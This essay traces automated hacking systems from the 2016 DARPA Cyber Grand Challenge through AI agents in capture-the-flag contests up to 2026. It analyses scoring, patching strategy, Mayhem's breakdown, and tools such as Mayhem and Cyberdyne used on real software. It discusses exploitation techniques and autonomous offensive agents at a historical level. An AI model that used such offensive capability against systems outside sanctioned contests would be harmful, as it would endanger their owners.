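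But DARPA ran the experiment only once, and the machines could watch and interfere with one another. Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), the Shellphish team's account of the contest, gives the official scores and the number of programs each machine exploited. The rankings in the last three columns come from Davidson, whose team built Xandra.

| System | Score | Programs exploited | Security | Offence | Availability |
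|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 6th | 6th | 1st |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 2nd | 1st | 5th |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 4th | 2nd | 6th |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 7th | 7th | 3rd |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 5th | 5th | 7th |

Shellphish's own count of successful attacks puts the seven machines in the same order as Davidson does for both security and offence. So the strange top row, in which the winner came sixth of seven on both, is probably right.

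### Heartbleed in five minutes

The organisers had hidden copies of famous flaws among the programs, and these impressed the audience most. One imitated the flaw behind SQL Slammer, the 2003 worm that took out 75,000 systems in under ten minutes. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that six of the seven machines patched it and six proved they could exploit it. Six also patched the copy of Heartbleed, though only one had a proof of vulnerability. Davidson says machines identified and patched such flaws, including the Crackaddr bug from the mail program sendmail, in under five minutes. Defense One credits Mechanical Phish with finding Crackaddr. A hacker called Visi, who helped to present the event, told Zurier it was "a huge deal" because people had needed days or weeks to patch these flaws by hand.

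The Heartbleed result is less impressive than it sounds. If six machines patched the flaw and only one could exploit it, the other five may have patched it without finding it. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain that Mechanical Phish applied general hardening to each program and made no direct use of the information it had about the flaw. Hardening can stop a real attack, so it counts as defence, but it isn't evidence that a machine had identified the bug.

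The machines were fast, at least on small programs. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* lists Rubeus and Xandra as the first to prove a flaw in one program, and Mayhem as the first in another. According to the score data, these first successes came in the third round, less than 20 minutes after the start.

Press reports of the totals need more caution. ITPro's *Should we be worried about robot bug hunters?* reported that the machines found 650 flaws and built 420 patches. The patch count is plausible if it includes every replacement program the seven machines submitted, since Mechanical Phish submitted 107 and Galactica 108. But 650 different flaws would mean about eight per program, and the qualifier's 131 programs had only 590 known flaws in total. Shellphish's tallies don't match 650 either. They show 1,692 successful attacks, and counting each program once per machine that exploited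 it gives 53. ITPro's number may include crashes or count the same flaw more than once.

Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, gave a much smaller figure in a message that *DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017) reproduces. The machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the 82 programs, and in at least five of those they found flaws that the programs' authors had not intended. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, the same type as the name that is too long for its space. Eagle thought that only one exploit had legitimately corrupted the heap, the memory that a program reserves while it runs, though he pointed out that every program managed its heap in a way that was new to the machines. At least one proof succeeded by luck. Price and colleagues report that a machine without a working exploit kept submitting random guesses at the four secret bytes and once guessed right.

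Nighswander (2017), who had worked on Mayhem, said in *CGC Wrapup Video* that most programs survived because Mayhem was broken for much of the contest. He joked about his own bias as he said it.

### How Mayhem won after it stopped working

Accounts of Mayhem's breakdown differ, probably because it failed gradually. Nighswander says it began to degrade around round 30. According to Phrack, it captured its last flag (a successful attack on one rival's copy of a program) around round 49. fuzyll (2016) found that it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds, and attributes this to a fault that made it receive data too slowly.

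fuzyll also published each machine's score for every round, next to what an entrant submitting nothing would have earned, and these figures show when Mayhem won. By the end of round 29, which was about noon, Mayhem was 11,701 points ahead of the imaginary idle entrant. At the end of the day it was 11,542 points ahead. It had earned its entire advantage in the first three hours, and over the other 66 rounds it did slightly worse than a machine that was switched off.

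Mayhem stopped working after round 49, but its rivals hardly gained on it. Xandra, which was still working, made up only about 1,500 of the 9,500 points between them in the remaining 46 rounds. Most of Mayhem's programs were in their original condition when it stalled, and they kept earning the baseline score for doing nothing.

The stall also distorts the offence ranking, which covers the whole day. In the first 49 rounds, Mayhem exploited ten programs, more than any other machine, and captured 185 flags, second only to Mechanical Phish's 206. Its strategy led it to patch only ten programs, which partly explains its sixth place in security and probably much of its first place in availability, since patches cause downtime.

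### The price of patching

Mechanical Phish generated patches for 78 of the 82 programs and usually installed them as soon as it could. Nobody exploited 62 of the programs, and patching each of those once would have wasted 12,400 points, at 200 points per patch. Shellphish, the team that built the machine, estimated that it actually lost about 17,000 points to downtime, partly because a timing bug made it submit several different patches for the same program.

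The decision had seemed reasonable beforehand. Shellphish expected machines to exploit about 70 percent of the programs because competitors in the qualifier had crashed about that share. LegitBS reported that the 28 teams there found flaws in more than 99 of the 131 programs. Both figures counted crashes, but the final required exploits. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 of the final's programs and produced only 15 exploits from them.

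Some of that gap came from ordinary mistakes. For example, one misplaced line of code stopped the machine from building exploits for any program made of several binaries, and Shellphish never fully traced some of its scheduling problems. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also point to a weakness in the method. A human attacker often uses other features of a program first, to arrange its memory so that the flaw becomes useful. Mechanical Phish could not plan such a sequence, so it relied on the fuzzer happening to find a crash with the memory already arranged.

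Its patches also did worse than expected. In tests on the qualifier's programs, fewer than 2 percent broke a program or slowed it too much, so Shellphish dropped most of the checks. In the final, the machine had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches, 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it down.

Other machines lost points in the same way. Davidson worked out what each machine's defences gained or cost it, separating the programs that somebody exploited from those that nobody did:

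| System | On programs somebody exploited | On programs nobody exploited | Net effect of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | +8,849 | −477 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | +15,071 | −13,441 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | +13,162 | −25,308 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | +473 | −10,901 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | +8,188 | −25,385 | −17,197 |
| Jima | +244 | −10,903 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | +3,280 | −27,971 | −24,690 |

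Only the top two systems were better off for defending. By this calculation, Crspy, which came last, would have come third if it had kept its exploits and never defended, assuming the other six played as they did.

Shellphish recalculated its own result under different strategies:

| What Mechanical Phish might have done | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything, as it did | 254,452 | 3rd |
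| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Attack, and patch a program only after exploiting it | 271,506 | 1st |
| Nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

The calculated score for never patching is 12,613 points above the real score. That is probably about right, since Davidson's figures imply a gain of 12,146. First place is less certain, because the margin over Mayhem is under 1,500 points and the calculation assumes that every other machine would have played the same way. Shellphish called the whole exercise "fantasy" and pointed out that Mayhem might have dominated the contest if it had not broken down.

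### An entrant that did nothing

The last row of that table drew the most comment, and fuzyll had reached the same conclusion independently. Counting each program once for every round it was in play gives 1,422 program-rounds, and fuzyll's published totals imply that an exploit worked against somebody in 259 of them. At 100 points for each of those and 200 for each of the rest, the idle entrant's total is:

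259 × 100 + 1,163 × 200 = 258,500

That is 4,048 points more than Mechanical Phish scored, so a team whose machine did nothing would have taken third place and $750,000.

Shellphish's figure is lower mainly because Shellphish assumed that once anyone had exploited a program, the idle entrant would lose that program in every later round. Even so, the idle entrant beat Mechanical Phish by 1,226 points.

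Both counts could be too generous. fuzyll warned that some exploits may have failed only because every rival had already patched. They would have worked against an idle machine, but they don't appear in the data as successes. Shellphish thought this unlikely to matter much, because Mayhem had patched so little that exploits could still hit it. fuzyll also cautioned that the count depends on the organisers having scored each round correctly.

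fuzyll also assumed that an untouched program always gets full marks for availability, but measurement error sometimes lowered the score slightly. In each program's first round, before anyone could have patched it, the seven machines' average availability ranged from 0.9824 to 0.9985. If the idle entrant had had the lowest of these figures all day, it would have scored about 253,950 and come fourth, with no prize.

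Mayhem's breakdown provides a rough check on fuzyll's baseline, because it left Mayhem idle for half the day. From round 50 to the end, Mayhem scored only 272 points less than the baseline, and from round 71 to round 94 the two matched exactly. At least for that half of the game, the baseline is close to what a real machine earned by doing nothing. Third place is the best estimate of where an idle entrant would have finished, but it isn't certain.

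fuzyll took the result as a sign of how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were, not as evidence that the game was badly designed. Adam Shostack, a security author, argued in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that nobody should judge DARPA or the contest by it. He wrote that scoring systems are very hard to design and that the idle entrant's place depended on the scores that teams happened to achieve.

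The formula supports much of this defence. An idle entrant could have scored anywhere from 142,200, if the machines had exploited every program in every round, to 284,400, if they had exploited none. Its score was near the top of that range because the machines exploited so little. Doing nothing would have been a terrible strategy against machines that were much better at attacking.

But the idle entrant would have scored zero under the qualifier's rules, in which the organisers attacked every program themselves. Price and colleagues accept that keeping those attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to defend and demonstrated their patching better.

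### How much to read into the ranking

On the night of the final, DARPA (2016) quoted Walker as saying that the contest had given "clear proof of principle" that machine-speed, scalable defence was possible. The final supports the claim about speed. Seven machines ran for more than nine hours without help, and between them they wrote working exploits for unfamiliar programs and installed patches within minutes. The claim about scalability is harder to justify, because each machine had 1,280 processor cores to look after about 15 small programs at a time.

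The final was also a poor test of the patches. On the 62 programs that nobody exploited, a useless patch scored as well as a perfect one that ran at the same speed. The scores also don't show whether patches created new flaws. Price and colleagues found no sign that any machine had exploited a flaw accidentally introduced by a rival's patch, but the attacks were so weak that patches may have introduced flaws nobody noticed.

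Measurement error may explain much of the order below first place. Shellphish had the worst luck with availability in those first rounds, 1.6 percentage points behind the luckiest team. It calculated that swapping the two teams' luck would close a gap of 3.2 percent in total score. The gap between second and third place was 2.9 percent, and the gaps from there down to sixth were smaller. DARPA took until 7 August to confirm who had come third. Mayhem's lead was too large for this kind of error to overturn.

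The machines could also slow each other down, or themselves. When Mechanical Phish patched one program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched programs collapsed, and it withdrew every patch in response. Over the next three rounds it scored about 4,900 points below the idle baseline. Shellphish blamed the collapse on a fault in the scoring. Price and colleagues describe a similar case in an unnamed team as self-inflicted, because one program used too much of the processor it shared with the others. Another team wrote exploits that went into an endless loop after scoring, which tied up the victim's processor. The organisers never determined whether this measurably affected any team's score.

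Even the count of exploits is an imperfect measure of what each machine could find. Each machine received a copy of the traffic reaching its own programs, including its rivals' attacks. In an exchange quoted in *CGC Wrapup Video* (Aitel, 2017), Jordan Wiens, who helped analyse the contest data, confirmed that replaying a captured exploit was "absolutely a thing". Some exploits were therefore copied from rivals. To mislead rivals that studied its patches, Rubeus also added a fake flaw that looked reachable on ordinary computers but not on the contest's own hardware, and several times a rival abandoned a working attack to pursue it.

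Dave Aitel, who started the mailing list where this discussion took place, asked in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Aitel, 2017) whether there was any real difference between the competitors, or whether the final score was "essentially noise" as a measure of which bugs each could find. Running the contest again would be the obvious way to find out, but Ryan Stortz, another list member, pointed out in April 2017 that DARPA had released neither the core of the operating system used on the day nor the scoring code. Even with both, according to a reply in Dailydave's *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), anyone rerunning the final would also have to reproduce the original processors' identifying codes, because Rubeus's decoy depended on them.

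## How machines did against human hacking teams

The day after the all-machine final, Mayhem joined the DEF CON CTF final of 5 to 7 August 2016, playing against 14 human teams that had qualified through a season of contests. It came last, as Walker had forecast.

| Place | Team | Score | Share of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP) | 113,555 | 100% |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 | 87% |
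| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 | 86% |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 | 69% |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 | 65% |
| 14 | Samurai | 73,368 | 65% |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 | 63% |

These scores come from LegitBS, which ran the contest, and match those on CTFtime, a site that keeps records of hacking contests. Mayhem finished 1,321 points (1.8 percent) behind Samurai, and the bottom seven teams were within about 8 percent of one another. PPP, Carnegie Mellon University's team, finished far ahead of all of them.

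The last column overstates how well Mayhem did. LegitBS had used the CGC's format, under which even an idle team could score well, so Mayhem's getting 63 percent of PPP's score doesn't mean it was nearly two-thirds as good.

Mayhem wasn't last the whole time. Brumley says it was beating some of the teams on two of the three days, and LegitBS says it pulled ahead of human teams many times. Vamosi interviewed Alex Rebert, who led Mayhem's team, for *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a podcast from the company that built Mayhem. Rebert remembers Mayhem being second or third from last during the main part of the contest, so it was probably beating only one or two teams at a time.

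The published scores also come from a rerun of the game. During the contest, LegitBS noticed that its referee was not re-running exploits in later rounds, although LegitBS had told some teams that it would. Teams that submitted a working exploit only once were therefore losing points. LegitBS later corrected the error and ran the game again to produce the final scores. But the rerun could not change the decisions teams had made during the contest, and the victims might have patched sooner if the exploits had hit them every round.

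### Conditions on both sides

LegitBS redesigned its contest so that a machine could play. Earlier finals had used many kinds of software, but in 2016 every program ran on DECREE, which suited Mayhem. But LegitBS gave the human teams a year's warning when it announced the plan at DEF CON in 2015, and it put DECREE puzzles into its qualifiers. PPP wrote its own analysis tools, including a small fuzzer. Some of its players had also worked on the CGC, including its captain, Tyler, who had spent two years on it and knew the format very well.

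The choice of programs favored the human teams. Tyler remembers a dozen or fewer, all very hard, while the 82 in the machine final had mostly been easy or medium. A machine's main advantage is working on many programs at once, but with only a dozen to study over three days, a large team can put several people on each.

Technical faults also hampered Mayhem. DARPA's organisers worried that details of their referee system might leak, so LegitBS had to write its own version and had little chance to test it with Mayhem. The new version swapped sender and receiver in its traffic records, so when PPP attacked Mayhem, the attack was recorded as Mayhem attacking PPP. The human players noticed and corrected the labels, but Mayhem could not interpret the records. This put it at a disadvantage, because players get many of their exploits by studying other teams' attacks. Rebert spent a night fixing the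 problem, and Mayhem then found a few more crashes.

That repair means Mayhem was not fully autonomous in this contest. The organisers had relaxed the rules to let people maintain it, though DARPA had forbidden this in the all-machine final.

Mayhem's patches also helped its opponents. Some players hid backdoors in their public patches to trap anyone who copied them. Tyler says PPP knew Mayhem didn't do this, so PPP sometimes installed Mayhem's patches instead of writing its own. Other teams did the same.

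At least once, Mayhem beat PPP to an exploit. PPP's players had found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place. George Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, thought it looked very annoying to exploit. He was still working on it when Mayhem used the bug against his team. Mayhem's exploit changed the last byte of an address so that the program restored the wrong variables, which made a second attack possible. Brumley, apparently describing the same bug, says Mayhem found this method in a fraction of a second.

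In August 2016, Mayhem, the best automated system, could do useful work on programs hard enough for a DEF CON final, but it still finished below every human team. Nobody knows how far below it would have finished in a fair match, because the faults hurt Mayhem, the choice of DECREE helped it, and one match isn't enough to separate the two effects. Ned, who worked on both Mayhem and PPP, told Vamosi that he still didn't know how Mayhem would have done on equal terms. The result is also weak evidence of how Mayhem would compare with ordinary security staff, because the 14 human teams were among the best in the world.

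### Shellphish and its machine

Shellphish was the only team to qualify for both contests, so it could run Mechanical Phish, its third-placed machine, alongside its own players. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that when a player explored a program, Mechanical Phish recorded the player's inputs and used them as starting points for its own search.

If a program begins with a login or the rules of a game, a fuzzer may spend hours on the opening screen, whereas a person reads the instructions and gets through in a minute. The fuzzer can then use the person's input to start deep inside the program.

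Mechanical Phish found more than half of the pair's flaws this way. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, it often found flaws it could not have found without human help.

This is the most interesting result of the weekend, but they don't say how many flaws there were, how hard those flaws were, or how many points they brought in. Shellphish came 10th, about 6,000 points ahead of Mayhem. Vamosi wonders whether that means a hybrid team isn't much of an improvement, but nobody knows where Shellphish would have finished without its machine. Rebert pointed out that if a hybrid team does well, the credit might belong to the people or to the system.

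Analysts had long directed the work themselves and used automated tools as aids, and the CGC had then removed people altogether. Based on the experiment, Shellphish proposed a general model in which the machine would direct the work and people would assist it. The machine would choose what analysis a program needed, split it into small tasks, and give some of those to people, who would not all need to be experts.

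Brumley's list of human and machine strengths fits the experiment well, but he divides the work differently from Shellphish. In his account, a person senses where to look and the machine then applies brute force there. In Shellphish's model, the machine chooses where to look and brings in people when it needs help.

The mixed-up traffic records suggest that people had another strength, which Brumley left out. PPP's players needed no special talent to notice something odd, see that the labels were reversed, and carry on. Rebert concluded that machines are "not very flexible".

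### Claude enters seven contests

Before the 2016 final, LegitBS wrote that it was confident "CGC-derived technologies are going to be a fixture in CTF from now on". Ned had no doubt that teams could automate far more of their play, but he thought most had little reason to put in the effort because they played as a hobby.

Language models made it much easier to enter a machine in a hacking contest, because a team could give a general-purpose model some standard hacking tools and let it try. In 2025, Anthropic entered its language model Claude in seven contests designed mainly for people.

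| Contest in 2025 | Claude's place | Teams | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| College network-defence qualifier, February | 10th | 28 | Not a puzzle contest |
| PicoCTF, aimed at high-school students, March | 297th | 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human, March | 30th | 161 | 19 of 20 |
| College network-defence regional, March | 6th | 9 | Not a puzzle contest |
| PlaidCTF, April | Unplaced | Not given | 0 |
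| DEF CON CTF qualifier, April | Unplaced | Not given | 0 |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies, June | 39th | About 180 | 15 of 30 |

Claude did less well than some of these rankings suggest. Only 6,533 of the PicoCTF teams solved anything, and in the defence qualifier, the attackers attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the human teams. Claude's score of zero at PlaidCTF, however, was typical, since about 70 percent of the teams there solved nothing.

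Claude had little human help, and more help would not necessarily have improved its results. In PicoCTF, it made its slowest progress when a researcher copied the puzzles into a chat window and discussed them with it. It did much better with direct access to hacking tools. In the Hack The Box contest, the researcher in charge, who was moving into a new apartment, started Claude 32 minutes late and went back to moving while it solved 19 puzzles.

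At Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 puzzles in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and dropped to 39th, because it had already solved nearly all the puzzles it could and people kept working on the rest.

Claude also failed in ways that people wouldn't. Nine years after the problem with Mayhem's traffic records, a harmless animation defeated it in the regional defence contest. One server showed an aquarium, drawn in moving text characters, to anyone who logged in. The fish filled up Claude's working memory, and software then summarised the session for a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the attempt to log in.

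Results also varied a lot with the contest. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026), a history by a security researcher who plays in capture-the-flag contests, follows several AI agents through two events in 2025. In the Hack The Box contest, four agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, and the best came 20th. In Cyber Apocalypse, a larger event with more varied puzzles, the best agent solved 20 of 62 and came 859th, behind about a fifth of the teams that solved at least one puzzle.

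### An agent at the DEF CON final

In August 2025, four months after Claude scored zero in the qualifier, a different AI agent won points in the DEF CON final. Twelve of more than 2,000 teams had qualified. Besides the main game of attack and defence, the final included LiveCTF, a knockout event in which one player from each team races an opponent to solve a puzzle that should take a top player less than an hour.

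SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), an account by a member of the eighth-placed team, describes how Blue Water won LiveCTF. At the start of each match, the team's player started an agent, then worked on the puzzle by hand. The agent solved three puzzles by itself over five matches. In one match, it solved the puzzle and submitted the answer while the player was still working. The rules allowed this, though some players thought it came close to cheating.

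The Maple Mallard Magistrates, an alliance that included PPP, won the whole contest. UBC Computer Science's *UBC wins fourth consecutive time at world-renowned "Capture the Flag" hacking competition* (2025), an account from the winners' side, says Blue Water's AI outperformed every human in LiveCTF. That is an overstatement if the agent solved three puzzles in five matches. As far as SRLabs could tell from the video, about ten copies of the agent were running with a skilled person beside them, so the matches were also not one against one.

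Blue Water finished second overall. The main game lasted three days, and teams had to attack, patch and keep their services running as their rivals adapted. The Magistrates' leader, Robert Xiao, said that many of his players worked through Saturday night and that the result was close.

### Agents in 2026

By the spring of 2026 agents were winning ordinary contests. Veria Labs came first of 688 teams in the contest at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, with a system that solved all 52 puzzles. Shapira notes that 16 teams had the maximum score, so a tiebreak decided their order. Claw-Stack reports in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that its AI system ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF, solved 40 of 44 puzzles and came 20th of 362.

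The Veria Labs system gave each puzzle to several language models at once, while another program passed useful discoveries between them. *CTFs in the AI Era* (Include Security, 2026) describes a winning agent of this kind and its effect on contests. If many teams solve every puzzle, the fastest wins, and speed depends on how many agents and processors a team can pay for.

sylvie (2026), who was in charge of the puzzles at a contest called RITSEC, reports that after an earlier qualifier, many people believed nobody could place well there without some use of language models. RITSEC banned them, and another contest, KalmarCTF, kept a separate scoreboard for humans. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids even automatic code completion, on the grounds that the models are too good at the puzzles and discourage beginners from learning. DEF CON in August 2026 also included a contest that only agents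 could play, AI Village's *HalCTF*. Under its rules, people built the agents but could not touch the targets, much as in 2016.

These rules make it hard to say what counts as a "human team" in 2026. The DEF CON qualifier in May allowed AI help as long as people led the effort. UFSCar CloudLabs' *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes a Brazilian alliance of about 73 people that played under this rule and came 28th of 686. Its rank reflects the combined work of people and agents, as do most other results from that year.

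South Korea's Codegate final in July is more useful because it ranked a machine as a separate entrant. The organisers built an "AI hacker" with the technical university KAIST and invited it to play (김, 2026, *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*). Twenty teams had qualified for the same division (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*). The machine was seventh at one point on the first day (김, 2026, *KAIST AI해커 7위*), but it finished 18th.

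Claude also rose early and fell later at Airbnb's contest. But the teams that beat the KAIST machine used AI too. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that skill in combining several AI models did much to decide the winner. The article also gives the view that the machine still fell short of human strategy and judgement on complex problems. This suggests that the machine at Codegate was weaker than good players using AI, but doesn't show that it was weaker than people alone.

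A Hack The Box event later that summer comes closer to testing that. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. Teams with agents solved puzzles faster, but the best team without them solved more.

Blue Water won the 2026 DEF CON final, with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797. The puzzles included a programming language made of bird emoji, which neither people nor models could have studied in advance. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the team, credits their skill and doesn't mention agents. Given what Blue Water did in 2025, the team probably used some.

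### Which human strengths were left

When Brumley argued for human creativity, he assumed that machines would look only for the flaws people had programmed them to find. Language models don't have that limit. The agents at BSidesSF solved every puzzle without being given a list of crash types. Language models can also read a puzzle's description and work out what a program is for, which was part of what Brumley meant by abstraction. OtterSec, a security firm that wants contests to change their format, says in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that the publicly available models of 2026 are better than the average CTF player and can solve medium-hard puzzles in a single attempt.

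People kept an advantage for longer on the hardest puzzles. In April 2026 Include Security judged that agents working alone could not solve most of the puzzles at DEF CON or at hxp, another very difficult contest. No contest described here took place after August 2026, so tests on simulated networks are a better guide to models released since then.

One puzzle from the 2026 DEF CON qualifier shows how people and agents could divide the work. The Brazilian team received photographs of paper strips printed with internet traffic, supposedly carried by pigeons. The strip with the administrator's eight-character login code was missing. Dozens of people were involved, many of them typing in the strips by hand. Then one of them, Henrique Marcomini, realised that the checksum of the packet containing the code, a number calculated from everything in the packet, depended on the missing characters.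 That cut the number of possible codes from about 4.3 billion to 34,800, few enough to try.

The method worked only if every other character in the packet was right, including a time that was also missing and had to be correct to the second. Two people got the time wrong. A third asked an agent to infer it from the timing of the other packets, and the agent got it right. A person had the idea and the machine supplied the precision, as one would expect from Brumley's list.

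The same team failed on another puzzle after both its people and its agents made mistakes. The puzzle was a radio recording, supposedly from the handsets that students use to answer questions in class. An agent fitted the signals to a grid of 32 tones, which the team believed in for a while. When the grid led nowhere, the team had agents try one decoding after another, much faster than people could have. But the people had assumed that the signals must contain student numbers, as a real system's would, so the agents were searching for something that wasn't there. Each tone stood for a character, and some of the characters spelled out the answer.

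The intuition that mattered most in 2026 may have been knowing when to stop an agent. Shapira cites figures from another Hack The Box event, NeuroGrid, in which 120 teams used AI and 958 didn't. Teams with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but among the top 5 percent the ratio was only 1.7. Stronger teams may have been more likely to use agents, as they were in Pogorelec's figures, which would explain part of the overall difference. Skilled players could tell when an agent was stuck and gave it a better direction. Some weaker teams kept following agents that were making no progress, and ended up 12.5 percent slower.

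## What became of the contest systems between 2016 and the next challenge

DARPA held no second contest of this kind until 2023. In the meantime, the people who had built the 2016 machines tried to run them on ordinary software and to find someone to pay for them. They had some success finding flaws, but automatic patching, which most of the forecasts about defence depended on, reached very few users.

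### Every program in Debian

Some expectations about Mayhem were older than the contest. Debian is a free collection of software, built around Linux, that runs on millions of computers. In *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security*, Rebert (June 2013) told Debian's developers that his group at Carnegie Mellon had run an early version of Mayhem on almost all of the roughly 23,000 programs in one release. The run had produced thousands of crashes, and he wanted to file about 1,200 bug reports.

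The group then repeated the exercise on a larger scale with an improved system, which Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014) describe in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*. The improvement, veritesting, dealt with programs like the one that counts how many of 100 characters are the letter B. It writes both outcomes for each character into one expression, rather than splitting in two at every character. In that expression, the count goes up by one if the character is a B and otherwise stays the same, so after 100 characters the system has one long expression to solve. The new system found the bug in such a program in 47 seconds, while four earlier systems, including the old Mayhem, failed to find it in an hour.

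The longer expressions are harder to solve, and the method goes back to ordinary splitting wherever a program calls the operating system. But tests on 1,023 common programs found 148 bugs with the method and 76 without it.

Brumley's 2018 article gives larger totals for Debian than the 2014 paper does:

| | Avgerinos and colleagues, 2014 | Brumley, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 33,248 | 37,391 |
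| Distinct bugs | 11,687 | 13,875 |
| Working exploits that open a command shell | 152 | 250 |
| Stated cost per bug | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| Stated cost per exploit | None | $21 |
| Cost per exploit implied by the other figures | $21.53 | $15.54 |

The $21 fits the 2014 counts, not the ones Brumley printed beside it. He probably took both prices from the earlier run and updated only the counts. The difference of a few dollars matters little here, but the prices also leave a lot out. The 28 cents covers only what the computing would have cost on rented Amazon servers. Reid, in notes also titled *Enhancing symbolic execution with veritesting*, calls it an imperfect measure, partly because sorting crashes into distinct bugs is approximate. The group counted two crashes as different bugs if they happened in different chains of function calls, so one programming mistake could count several times.

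Brumley compared the $21 with the $145,000 that a hacker known as Loki won in 2016 for three browser exploits, or about $48,000 each. That comparison overstates Mayhem's advantage. Browser makers had spent years and a lot of money on defences, while some of the Debian programs lacked even standard protections. Maintainers switched these on in at least 29 programs after seeing the reports. The comparison also measures prize money against computing costs.

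Most of the bugs weren't security problems, as Rebert (2013) confirmed in a follow-up message, though he thought it highly likely that some were. Mayhem had tested input that a user can type, store in a file or set in the program's environment, but not input that arrives over a network. Someone who can already type commands on a computer usually gains nothing by making a program open a command shell unless, for example, the program runs with an administrator's powers no matter who starts it.

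The tests were also shallow, because nobody could prepare 33,248 programs by hand. Every program got the same settings, mostly with no more than 24 characters of file or keyboard input. About 9,500 programs never reached a decision that depended on the input.

By the time of the paper, the group had reported 1,043 crashes, each with an input that reproduced it, and Debian had marked none of them as unreproducible. Maintainers had fixed 162 bugs, and a later count put the total at 229, about 2 percent of the 11,687 bugs. Finding the right developer and handling possible security holes responsibly took up most of the group's time. The computing had cost the equivalent of about $3,300, but nobody estimated the other costs.

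A reader in 2014 could reasonably have concluded that crashes in ordinary Linux programs were already easy to find. The study gave much less reason to expect that well-defended software would be easy to exploit, or that anyone would fix the bugs the machine found. One person who heard about the 1,200 crashes went to work for Brumley's company, and describes the decision in ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*. The same post reports that after the contest Mayhem found more than ten bugs in about 60 hours in code that others had already fuzzed heavily. That result is more impressive than most of the Debian bugs, although it was reported by ForAllSecure, which sells Mayhem.

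### Preparing a program for the machine

Testing one program thoroughly takes more preparation than the Debian study allowed. Trail of Bits learned this with Cyberdyne, which had found the second-most bugs in the 2015 qualifier. Cyberdyne did not reach the final as its own entry, but Raytheon's team, Deep Red, used an improved version for much of its bug-finding. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) explains how Trail of Bits then got the system to work on ordinary Linux software.

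Cyberdyne's developers could have added Linux support, but they would have had to describe hundreds of system calls to the symbolic engine, which can fail to explore part of a program if a description is missing. Avgerinos and colleagues saw this with pinky, a small program that lists who is logged in. A rival tool covered 50 percent more of pinky's code than theirs did, mainly because theirs couldn't handle one kind of network request the program makes.

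Trail of Bits moved the programs to DECREE instead. An engineer merged the source code of a program and everything it depended on into one file, then linked that file to a substitute for the standard Linux library. The substitute used only DECREE's seven system calls and faked the rest. Most of the fakes returned either success or an error indicating that the function didn't exist. Others needed more care, such as the fake clock, which had to give a date close to the present and never run backwards.

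Putting everything in one file also let the engineers strip out unused library code, which left Cyberdyne with less to analyse, since a typical program uses a small part of each library it loads. But the method needs source code, which the contest machines had not required. It also can't handle programs that depend on graphics or on sharing memory with other programs. Goodman and Dinaburg thought the best targets were compression libraries, image decoders and other code that reads complicated files.

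Goodman and Dinaburg's first paid job for Cyberdyne was an audit of zlib in August 2016, the month of the final. Nearly every program that compresses data uses zlib. The client was a fund run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. As far as Goodman and Dinaburg knew, nobody had paid for an automated security audit before. It cost thousands of dollars less than a human audit.

A person still had to do a lot of work before the audit could start. Software projects all have slightly different build instructions, and some won't build with the compiler Cyberdyne needed. A library is also harder to test than an application because it does nothing until another program calls it, so someone has to write small programs, which Trail of Bits called drivers, to feed input to each function. Writing good drivers for a shared library requires a thorough understanding of its intended use, and the documentation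 is sometimes poor.

Cyberdyne found no memory errors in zlib. Goodman and Dinaburg had expected this because many people had already checked the code, and they concluded that the parts they had assessed were "highly unlikely" to contain such errors. Cyberdyne ran 98 percent of the lines in one decompression file, but only 44 percent in the main compression file and none in a file that no driver used. A clean result from a fuzzer is weak evidence about code it has barely run. In 2022 zlib's maintainers fixed a memory-corruption flaw in the compression code. The flaw was already in the version Cyberdyne had audited, but it takes unusual data to trigger, and human reviewers had also missed it for more than a decade.

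### Rewriting and attacking larger programs

Shellphish had difficulty with size. Mechanical Phish patched a binary by converting it to assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. It then inserted the new checks and rebuilt the binary. Inserting anything moves everything after it, so each address that points past the insertion has to change.

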